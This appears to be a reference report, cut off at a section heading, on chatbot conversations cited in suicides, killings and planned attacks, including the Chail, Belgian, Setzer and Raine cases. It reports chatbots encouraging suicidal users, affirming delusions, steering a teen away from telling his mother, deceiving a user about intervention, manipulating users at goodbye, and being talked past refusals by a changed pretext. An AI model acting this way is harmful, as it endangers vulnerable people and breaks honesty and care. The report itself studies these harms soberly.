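# Chatbots implicated in suicide and violence: what the documented cases show

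## What counts as a case, and what is the evidence made of?

Since 2023, families, prosecutors, state governments and journalists have linked conversations with AI chatbots to suicides, killings and planned attacks. In one of the earliest deaths to draw wide attention, a Belgian father in his thirties killed himself after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. Most of the later cases concern ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, or Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies on which people talk to invented characters. Those two companies faced at least ten lawsuits by the end of 2025, according to the psychiatrist Joe Pierre's *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026). More have followed, and no court has yet tested most of the claims in these lawsuits.

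### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It composes a reply by making that prediction over and over. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) explain in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* that each prediction depends on the text in the "context window", which contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. Training determines which continuations the model is more likely to produce.

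One consequence that matters in nearly every case is that each reply builds on what has already been said in the conversation. Roine and her co-authors give the example of the two hours that Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, spent with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. When Roose asked how it felt about its rules, its replies became emotional, and later it declared its love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to sounding like a search engine.

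A character prompt uses the same mechanism on purpose. It describes a persona, with a name, a manner and perhaps a relationship to the user. Having this description in the context window makes in-character replies the most likely. Saved memory carries details from earlier chats into new ones, so a belief or mood from one month can affect a reply in the next. ChatGPT does this unless the user turns memory off.

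A safeguard is any measure meant to catch a dangerous exchange. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience, describes several. Developers train the model to respond with care or refuse. Filters react to particular words or phrases. A classifier, a second program that sorts messages by risk, can display a banner with a hotline number. The usual result is a crisis referral, a reply that points the user to a hotline, a clinician or another person. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed conversations about self-harm to the police or connected the user directly to a human helper. The simplest filters judge one message at a time. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have acknowledged that safety is harder to maintain as a conversation grows longer.

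Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots built for an ongoing personal, often romantic, relationship with a character. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are sold for any task. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of about 45 million monthly users for Character.AI in 2025 and about 850 million weekly users for ChatGPT that December.

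Whether a chatbot is marketed as a general-purpose assistant or a companion is a poor guide to how people use it. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm that people had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, figured in 68% of the reports, and companionship was the most common reason for use.

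### Which deaths count

In this reference, a case is a suicide, suicide attempt, killing or planned attack in which someone publicly cites a chatbot conversation as a factor. The bar has to be low so that disputed cases can be included. Of the two best-known public registers, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms in which an AI system is implicated. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must have led to the harm, directly or indirectly. Read strictly, that definition would exclude a disputed suicide until someone had established that the chatbot contributed to it. The looser definition allows the death to be listed without settling that question, so its inclusion is not evidence that the chatbot contributed.

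Under an even looser definition, the categories stop meaning much. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sorts cases from press reports by type and lists under "homicide" a lawsuit over a teenage boy whose chatbot allegedly called killing one's parents "reasonable", although nobody has reported a killing. It also lists Jaswant Singh Chail, a 21-year-old Englishman who plotted to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, under both homicide and psychosis. By the definition used here, Chail's is one case, a planned attack, and the boy's is not a case unless evidence of a plan emerges.

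This report leaves out deaths that followed bad medical or drug advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes an October 2026 lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the medicine that kept their daughter alive. Such claims are serious and may be easier to win, but they involve nobody who meant to die or to kill. The dispute is about whether the advice was wrong and whether the person followed it, and medical experts can say a good deal about both. In a suicide or a killing, a human decision comes between the conversation and the death, and most of the argument over causation is about that decision. Counting the two kinds of case together would make the chatbot's role in suicides and killings look clearer than it is.

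The cases that remain sort by the role the chatbot played, or allegedly played. Some fit more than one.

- Confidant to a suicidal person. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit quotes him telling it that nobody else knew of his earlier attempts. What needs establishing in such a case is how the replies changed over time and whether they steered him towards other people or away from them.
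- Partner in a delusion. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg of Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. A lawsuit covered by Fortune (2025) alleges that Soelberg, already unstable, met a version of ChatGPT "deliberately engineered to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic", that is, inclined to flatter and agree. The order of events is important here: which beliefs did Soelberg bring, and which first appeared in a reply?
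- Source of information for an attack. Florida's attorney general is investigating ChatGPT's part in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, because the accused man had consulted it beforehand. An obvious rejoinder is that a search engine might have served as well.
- Recipient of a disclosed plan. Months before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the attacker's account over violent content. It did not tell the police, having judged that the activity fell short of a credible or imminent plan. The replies matter less in this kind of case than what the company's staff knew.

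### What each kind of evidence can bear

The best evidence of what passed between a user and a chatbot is the full log. It shows the wording, order and timing of the messages, who first raised the subject of suicide, and how often a crisis referral appeared. It can't show what else was happening in the person's life or what they would have done without the chatbot, and a user's copy doesn't normally include the developer's system prompt. Complete logs are also scarce. Roine and colleagues, citing the family's complaint, note that Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old whose family is suing OpenAI, deleted nearly all his chats before his death. The record in the Raine case is much fuller, but OpenAI first gave the transcripts to the court under seal. By December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, which left the court to decide what the public may read.

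Exhibits in a criminal trial come next. The defence can challenge them, and a prosecutor who misquotes a message risks the case. Chail's exchanges with "Sarai", a Replika companion, became public this way. Such exhibits are limited because prosecutors pick messages that prove planning or intent, and a jury can convict without deciding whether the chatbot made a difference.

Other evidence comes from chat excerpts quoted in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. A complaint states allegations, not findings, and the family's lawyers choose what to quote. Roine and colleagues, who rely on such excerpts, acknowledge that the lawyers built a narrative out of the logs. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a statement by OpenAI, the defendant in the Raine case, objects that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that "require more context", but does not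 call the quotations false. Complaints therefore seem to be good evidence that the software produced a certain sentence and poor evidence of how typical that sentence was. A terrible reply is still terrible if it was rare, but an excerpt can leave out the surrounding replies, which may have urged the user to call someone.

Company statements are harder to assess. Only the company holds the account history, the record of which model version answered, and the list of messages its filters flagged. But a company facing a lawsuit also chooses what to disclose. Its admissions deserve more weight than its defences. OpenAI's acknowledgement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations is strong evidence because it helped the plaintiffs. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks readers to reserve judgement because these cases involve many circumstances "often not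 reflected in the initial filings". That is probably true, but outsiders can't check it while the records stay sealed.

Relatives know things that no log contains, such as whether the person was sleeping, working or seeing friends, but they reconstruct events after a catastrophe. Of the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, 95 came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The second group reported isolation more often, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight more often, by 38. People with delusions may not recognise them, or relatives may write in about the worst cases; both explanations are consistent with the study. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because the version for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from others but none about earlier diagnoses.

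In the same study, clinicians agreed much more on whether a report described a death by suicide than on what the chatbot had done. They worked in pairs, coding each report separately, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa was 1.00 for whether a report described a death by suicide, 0.52 for whether it described delusions, and 0.44 for whether the chatbot had encouraged harm.

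Press reports generally rank last as evidence, though the best are based on chat logs that the reporters have read at length. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases, all from September 2025 to January 2026. Of the 61 articles with usable data on evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents. So reporters tend to see the conversation but not the clinical history. Most of the articles described the causal link cautiously, most often as "alleged." The study's percentages are based on articles, so a death covered in ten articles counts ten times as much as a death covered in one.

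### How a death becomes a known case

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm and connect it with an AI system, a record must survive and reach someone willing to report it, and the database must pick up the report and find that it fits the rules. Chatbot deaths are probably most often missed because nobody makes the connection or no record survives. A family has to suspect that the conversations exist, get into the phone or account, and find the history intact. The parents of a 29-year-old American woman who died in February 2025 discovered her long exchanges with ChatGPT only five months later. If they hadn't looked, her death would not be on any list. Other families presumably find such conversations and keep them private.

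Lawyers also influence which cases become public. They now advertise for clients in these cases, according to Pierre in Psychiatric Times. A law firm has good reason to prefer a client whose chat log survives and a defendant able to pay. Cases also become public in batches, when lawyers choose to announce them. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI in one press release, with links to the complaints. One concerned Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose death in the Middle East became widely known through his parents' lawsuit in San Francisco.

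The evidence is geographically skewed for this reason and others. Chung and colleagues searched only in English and French, and 48 of their 71 articles came from US outlets. North Americans sent more than two thirds of the reports in the Human Line Project's collection. Incident databases depend on the news media and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that all of its accounts came from third parties and that slow harms, such as growing dependence, rarely produce a reportable event.

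A list assembled this way can't show how often chatbot conversations lead to harm, because it leaves out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, and anyone whom a reply persuaded to seek help. It also can't show which chatbots are riskier. ChatGPT appears in 72% of the articles that Chung and colleagues gathered, but it is also the most widely used chatbot.

Trends in incident counts can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American incidents in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but with duplicates and general articles removed, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor can log articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events, and it also includes general articles about the problem.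 A search of the AI Incident Database for the same kind of harm found two for 2024 and six for 2025.

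## What happened in the companion-app cases?

A few companion-app cases come up in nearly every discussion of chatbots and death, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A court has heard evidence and made findings in only one of them, the prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail. The account of the Belgian case relies on chat logs read by newspaper reporters, and most of what the public knows about the American cases comes from families who sued.

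### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

Police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was armed and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) covers the chat evidence in detail because the psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's state of mind.

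By his own account, Chail conceived the plan months before he joined Replika. He told a psychiatrist that it dated from early 2021 and that his main aim was to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for police and army posts, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought his weapon on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. By Christmas he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, the companion he created there, according to Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023) for the BBC, which works out to over 200 a day.

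On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin. According to Gizmodo, the reply, which the prosecutor read out in court, began "I'm impressed". When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die achieving his purpose, the character answered that it wanted to prevent that and his purpose was to live. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him. Two days later he wrote that he would die the next day. It replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. The character objects to Chail dying, but in the extracts Hilliard cites it never objects to his plan to kill.

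Chail was also isolated and depressed. His twin sister had left for university, his grandmother had died, and he had experienced imaginary figures since childhood. Two psychiatrists who had treated him thought he had become psychotic, but the prosecution's expert, Professor Blackwood, disagreed. The experts disagreed less about the chatbot. Dr Brown, one of the treating psychiatrists, thought Chail's loneliness and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it seemed to have given. Blackwood thought its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions.

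Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, and possibly from September, and that his belief that he was talking to an angel through the app was a delusion. But the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness, and so before Replika. Hilliard made no finding that the app caused the attack, and he accepted that Chail abandoned the attack because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. Sarai seems to have strengthened a plan already under way, offered a reunion after death that Chail called quite a big motive, and then helped to stop him. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

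### "Pierre" and "Eliza"

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) draws on a two-hour interview with the Belgian father's widow and on the conversations saved on his computer and phone. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their children.

Pierre was a health researcher who had put his doctorate on hold. Over about two years he became obsessed with climate change, withdrew from his family and turned to religion. He came to believe that only technology, especially AI, could prevent disaster. About a year before his death, Claire pressed him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist saw no reason to keep or treat him. In his last six weeks he talked to Eliza morning and evening.

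Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert who met the family, told La Libre that the first exchanges were fairly standard. Later, the chatbot went along with nearly everything Pierre said. It told him that his wife and children were dead, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Claire says he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence. In their last conversation, Eliza asked why he hadn't acted sooner if he wanted to die. His answers imply that he had already attempted suicide once since he began talking to the chatbot, though nobody quoted in the article mentions this. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that the chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts.

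Claire is convinced he would be alive without Eliza, and the psychiatrist he saw occasionally agreed. Both knew him, but neither could know what he would have done otherwise, and he was already unwell before he found the app, having had a crisis a year earlier. The logs are better evidence than either opinion. In them, Eliza affirmed a suicidal man's beliefs and added false ones of its own, though readers have seen only the extracts La Libre chose.

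Chai's founders accepted responsibility for how the character talked, though not for the death. In Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), co-founder Thomas Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame the underlying open-source model, because Chai itself had done "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging".

### Two teenagers on Character.AI

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, killed herself in November 2023 after long use of several Character.AI characters. She confided suicidal thoughts mainly to one based on Hero, from the video game *Omori*. She had sexually explicit conversations with others, some taken from children's series, and the bots reportedly often began these conversations. Her family later sued. The public account relies heavily on their side of the case, so it is hard to judge how the bots' replies changed over time.

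Much more information is available about Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida. He downloaded the app in April 2023, just after turning 14, and used it for ten months. After his death, his mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, got into his account and recovered some of the conversations. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) quotes them at length.

Setzer tried various characters at first, including a teacher that turned a classroom scene into sexual role-play. From that summer he talked almost daily to one based on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that were romantic and often sexual. Over the same months he quit basketball and fell asleep in class after a very long session. He had never been in trouble at school before, but he received two demerits in September and seven in October. This sequence fits Garcia's belief that the app changed him, but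 he may also have been becoming depressed and using the app more for that reason. Before he began talking mainly to the Daenerys character, he had told a "therapist" character that nobody loved him.

Published chats show that in September he told another character of this kind that he was thinking of killing himself. It asked him not to and suggested family, friends or a suicide hotline. "You really don't understand," he answered. His mother told a US Senate committee that when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said that it wasn't human and that he needed a person who could help (Garcia, 2025). She may have meant the Daenerys character, in which case her testimony is consistent with this exchange. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, alleges more broadly that the system failed to activate meaningful safeguards. One character did suggest a hotline, but he brushed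 this aside and carried on with another character, and no adult heard about it. Garcia says the platform had no way to alert one.

Late in 2023 he began to write of "coming home" to Daenerys. The chatbot urged him to come quickly and once told him not to entertain the romantic interest of other women. On 28 February 2024, days after his mother confiscated his phone, he found it and asked the character what it would say if he could come home right now. It told him to do so. He died seconds later, according to the complaint as reported in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*.

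Anyone who knows the outcome reads that last reply as an invitation to die. On its own, it reads like a line from a love story, and a filter that looks for words about suicide would find none. There were more warning signs in his earlier messages, where he had written that his loneliness was unbearable and that everything would be all right once they were together. A friend who read those messages would probably have asked what he meant.

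The founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had reason to know of this weakness. They had led the engineering of Meena, an earlier Google chatbot. Former Google employees, speaking anonymously, told Barron that the Meena team could get the model to respond properly to a plain statement of suicidal intent but struggled with the indirect way suicidal people often speak. Google held the project back in 2021, partly because of such cases, and the two men left to start their own company. Lawyers for both founders did not respond to Barron. If the employees' recollections are accurate, the danger was foreseeable three years before Setzer died.

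Character.AI argued in court that its characters' words were protected speech. The app displayed a reminder in small type that everything the characters say is made up. The company and Google settled with his family in January 2026, before the logs could be tested at trial.

Both teenagers filled pages with the phrase "I will shift", a reference to "reality shifting", the idea that a person can move their consciousness into another world, often a fictional one. Tech Justice Law alleges that the chatbot kept steering Setzer back to the subject. But the idea was popular among teenagers online before either of them used Character.AI, so the shared phrase doesn't show that they got it there. A character that promises to be waiting in the other world may still have made the idea more dangerous.

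### The Texas lawsuit and a death on the way to New York

In December 2024, two Texas families sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024). One family alleges that a chatbot character brought up self-harm with their 17-year-old son unprompted and described it as feeling good for a moment, and that he then began to hurt himself. They also allege that when he complained about limits on his screen time, a character compared the limits to the kind of emotional abuse that might drive a child to murder.

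The alleged reply is a grave thing to tell an angry teenager, but it is a remark about why such killings happen, not an instruction to commit one. The lawsuit doesn't meet the definition of a case used here. It is still useful because the chatbot allegedly sided with a user against his parents, and parents are often best placed to step in.

Thongbue Wongbandue's death is a borderline case for another reason. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had been having romantic chats with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. It repeatedly told him that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He had been having episodes of confusion, and his family could not talk him out of the trip. He fell while hurrying for a train and died three days later, on 28 March 2025. He meant no harm to himself or anyone else, so his death also falls outside the definition. Although the fall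 was an accident, the causal link is in one respect clearer than in the suicides, because he is unlikely to have set out if he had known that Billie was not a real person.

### What the characters had in common

Users write many of the characters on Chai and Character.AI. A creator on Chai could supply a first message, facts for the bot to remember and a prompt to shape the conversation. Character.AI worked similarly and also let users rate each reply with stars, which influenced later replies. A bot with such a prompt is likely to stay in character even when a user talks about death.

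In the logs of Chail, Pierre and Setzer, the chatbot's character professed love for the user. A lover in a story wants the other person to come closer, so when a user begins to describe death as the way to be together, the in-character reply is to encourage them, which is the opposite of the safe reply. Sarai agreed with Chail that they would reunite in death, Eliza promised Pierre a shared paradise, and Daenerys asked Setzer to hurry.

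The chatbots could break character, but they did not do so reliably. On 18 December Chail suggested that Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it replied that it was a robot "through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. Setzer's crisis referral came from a separate character and had no visible effect on what Daenerys wrote. Blackwood, who thought Chail sane, believed he always knew that Sarai was software, but knowing this did not protect him.

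Setzer was a minor, and his recovered chats also include sexual content. Several other claims remain allegations, including Garcia's statement that a character passed itself off as a licensed psychotherapist, the accounts of bots starting sexual conversations with Peralta, and the Texas family's claim about self-harm. Chat logs can't settle the families' broadest charge, that the companies designed the apps to be addictive, because it concerns intent. Some evidence from outside the lawsuits suggests that such apps work to keep users from leaving. In 2025, Harvard Business School researchers found that five of six companion apps, including Chai, answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages.

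The companies reasonably argue that interrupting every mention of death would ruin the tragedies and horror stories people write with these characters. Chai told Australia's online safety regulator that it deliberately avoids sentiment analysis, which scores the mood of a text, because it is "technically inappropriate" for storytelling. It looks instead for signs of what the user is trying to do. But users may express real suicidal thoughts through a story, as Setzer apparently did.

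### What the companies changed

Chai acted within weeks of the Belgian death. Its other co-founder, William Beauchamp, told Vice that the company had worked "around the clock" on a feature that placed a helpful text under any discussion of something unsafe. He sent a screenshot of a character responding to a question about suicide with a hotline. Vice's reporters then tried the app and found that it would still provide harmful information about suicide when asked explicitly. The test was informal, with no count of attempts, but explicit requests are the easiest to catch. Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of the Italian data protection authority, later made his own Chai companion and told it that he was tired of living. He wrote in September 2024 that its replies had encouraged suicidal intent.

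It is still unclear how well Chai's safeguards work. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companies questions covering July to September 2025. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai among those that did not direct users to help when they mentioned self-harm. But the report also includes Chai's statement that it passes such messages to a second model, which offers "resources and de-escalation". The regulator ran no technical tests, so its findings don't show which account is correct.

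Changes to a companion app can also harm users. When Replika restricted erotic role-play in 2023, some users who had come to depend on it went into crisis, Vice reported. The company later restored the feature for some of them.

Character.AI removed the Daenerys characters and, in December 2024, introduced a separate model for under-18s, with filters on users' messages and the model's replies. It also added clearer disclaimers and a notice after an hour of continuous use. Some users complained that the characters had become bland. Moderation of user-made characters was still patchy. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Garcia had found chatbots imitating her dead son on the platform.

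Character.AI told eSafety that by the third quarter of 2025 it pointed users to help whenever their messages matched a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. For under-18s, it also ran a classifier over the model's replies. A list of such terms would be unlikely to include "come home". The classifier might do better if it considers the whole conversation. The company said it was still developing a tool to detect distress.

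In October 2025 Character.AI went much further, announcing that from 25 November under-18s could no longer hold open-ended chats with its characters. They could still read their old conversations and make videos and images. This removes the problem of characters that won't leave their roles, but only for children the company recognises as under 18. Meta's response was narrower. It said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations, and talk of suicide and self-harm, with teenagers. Neither change would have helped Pierre, Chail or Wongbandue, who were adults.

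Character.AI's ban can work only if the company can tell which users are under 18. During the period eSafety examined, none of the four services had robust age checks; they relied on app-store ratings or on the age that users gave. eSafety reports, based on the company's own account, that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and closed its chats to children there. A proper test would use accounts posing as teenagers, or compare how many children used the chats before and after. The regulator's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 found that 5% had used Character.AI at some point, but that figure includes any former users, so it can't show whether children stopped. The company's future is also uncertain, because it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing potential liability from litigation among its reasons, and agreed to sell assets to Disney.

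Even a ban that kept every child out might only move some of them to other chatbots. In the same survey, 79% of children had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8% had used a companion. Of those who had used either, 22% said they had talked to it about their feelings or problems in their lives. Most of these children must have been talking to general-purpose assistants, which Character.AI's ban does not cover.

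## What happened in the suicides that followed long use of ChatGPT?

ChatGPT doesn't play a character unless a user gives it one. At least five of the eight people in this section first used it for schoolwork or to fix a computer, and began to confide in it only later. Seven of the families have sued OpenAI, and most of the suits are part of one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Their allegations are still untested. In several cases the public knows little beyond a summary by the family's lawyers, but much more is known about Adam Raine's case.

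### Adam Raine

The fullest account of Adam's last months is the *First Amended Complaint* (2025) filed by his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, in which their lawyers quote his chats at length. Adam was 16 and lived in California with his parents and three siblings. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. He also asked it about the rules for teenage drivers and which degree he would need to become a doctor.

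Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely, anxious and bored but not sad. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. His dog and grandmother had both died recently. He told ChatGPT that life seemed meaningless, but that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out.

In December he wrote that knowing suicide was possible calmed him when his anxiety was bad. ChatGPT answered that he was not alone, and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". A counsellor might say something similar, but would then ask how close he was to acting on the thought.

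The family alleges that from January he asked ChatGPT about methods and it gave him information, sometimes with crisis resources attached. If it resisted, he could get an answer by giving a different reason for asking. The family alleges that ChatGPT had told him what kind of reason would work.

Some of ChatGPT's replies were better. On 10 March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal. It replied that he was describing suicidal ideation, and that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. When he said he would kill himself that night, it gently suggested that he reach out for help, and did so again as he repeated the message. This account comes from the family's own lawyers, who object that the conversation then continued.

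According to the complaint, Adam attempted suicide four times between 22 March and 4 April. After the second attempt, he tried to let his mother see an injury, but she didn't comment. ChatGPT, which had earlier told him how he might cover it, wrote that her silence must feel like proof that he could disappear unnoticed, and added, "You're not invisible to me."

After the third attempt, on 27 March, ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT replied that for now it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, writing, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."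 It offered to help him work out who would be safest to tell, or to keep the matter "just here, just us."

This is the most damaging exchange for OpenAI in the complaint. Adam had described something that might have saved him, and ChatGPT steered him away from it. It may have been echoing his disappointment with the talk he had just had, which would explain the advice, but it's hard to imagine any surrounding messages that would make it good advice.

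In the early hours of 10 April he wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT told him that he did not owe them his survival, and offered to help him write them a letter before August, when he then planned to die. The following night he sent a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT assessed them technically and said that they could talk about whatever lay behind the question. He died soon afterwards, on 11 April 2025, and his mother found his body a few hours later. Few people shown that photograph would have waited to intervene, though the August date may have made the danger look less immediate.

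### What the numbers in the complaint can show

The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, six times as many. The comparison sounds worse than it is, because a reply urging someone to ring a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and ChatGPT tends to write more than its users. The counts also don't show what ChatGPT's replies said, which matters more than how often they mentioned suicide.

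According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. Its saved memory recorded that he was 16 and had called it his "primary lifeline". The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation in response to any of this.

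Yet the same software gave his last photograph a self-harm score of 0%. A safeguard based only on the newest item would have missed that photograph, the most dangerous item he sent. With even a simple running count of earlier flags, OpenAI could have identified him weeks before. The family says the company could analyse whole conversations this way but did not use that ability to intervene.

The family also blames two changes to OpenAI's instructions for its models. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse self-harm content. The new instruction was to give users space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day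 in January to more than 300 by April, which the family attributes to the February change. The timing fits, but he was already getting worse, and a deepening crisis could produce the same rise. It is also unclear how much the old rule would have helped him. As quoted in the complaint, the rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That would exclude much of what he allegedly received about methods, but not necessarily a conversation about how he felt.

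### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the full chats show ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. The company added that he found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service, and that he misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use.

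Evidence from Adam's family and their lawyers largely confirms that ChatGPT pointed him to help. Matthew Raine saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database. The Washington Post, which got Adam's account data from the family's lawyers, counted 74 warnings against suicide, a figure repeated in Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life*. OpenAI's total may be higher because it includes suggestions that he talk to someone he trusted. The complaint describes seven months of use, while OpenAI counts about nine, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The complaint starts from his regular use, so he may have tried ChatGPT earlier.

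His earlier suicidal thoughts are hardly in dispute either, since the complaint itself quotes him telling ChatGPT the day before he died that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. So ChatGPT did not give him the idea, but it could still have made him more likely to act on it, or made it less likely that anyone would find out in time.

OpenAI also says in its filing that, by Adam's own account, he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. This is relevant to why he died, but it is a weak defense of the exchange of 27 March. If he was trying and failing to get someone's attention, it was even more important that ChatGPT not talk him out of trying again.

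### Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking

The Tech Justice Law Project lists seven suits over GPT-4o that two groups of lawyers filed on 6 November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that four of them concerned suicides. For three of these deaths, the details here come mostly from the lawyers' own summaries in Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm* (2026), a page that also invites new clients.

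Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, began using ChatGPT for homework more than a year before Adam Raine's death, according to court documents cited by PolitiFact. His family alleges that he came to depend on it and withdrew from the people around him. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies, the family says the harm began with the upgrade to GPT-4o and blames ChatGPT for his mental illness as well as his death.

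His case stands out for its last conversation, which lasted about four hours. His family says ChatGPT reinforced his plans throughout. CNN, which reviewed the chats, reported that the chatbot gave him a hotline number only near the end. A yes-or-no record of whether he received a crisis referral would be marked yes, but would leave out the hours of conversation before it.

Lacey was a 17-year-old high school student in Georgia. He too first used ChatGPT for homework, then turned to it for support as his depression worsened. His family alleges that when he asked about suicide, it gave him dangerous information instead of interrupting and sending him to someone who could help. This lawsuit is the hardest to assess because he deleted nearly all his chats. The surviving exchange may be damning, but it can't show how often ChatGPT had pointed him to help before, or whether his dependence on it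 grew as his family describes.

Enneking, who was 26, talked to ChatGPT for months about anxiety, questions about his gender identity and suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law, which also represents his mother, alleges that ChatGPT coached him through a plan. His case stands out because his family says the chatbot suggested that a specific, imminent threat would trigger intervention, so he disclosed his plan and waited for help that did not come.

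If the log confirms this, ChatGPT gave a suicidal man false information about what its maker would do, and he relied on it. Enneking waited, which also suggests that part of him wanted someone to stop him, as Adam Raine had said outright of himself. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who would be notified if the user might need support. This is closer to what Enneking seems to have expected, but it applies only to users who have named a contact beforehand.

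### Austin Gordon and Sophie Rottenberg

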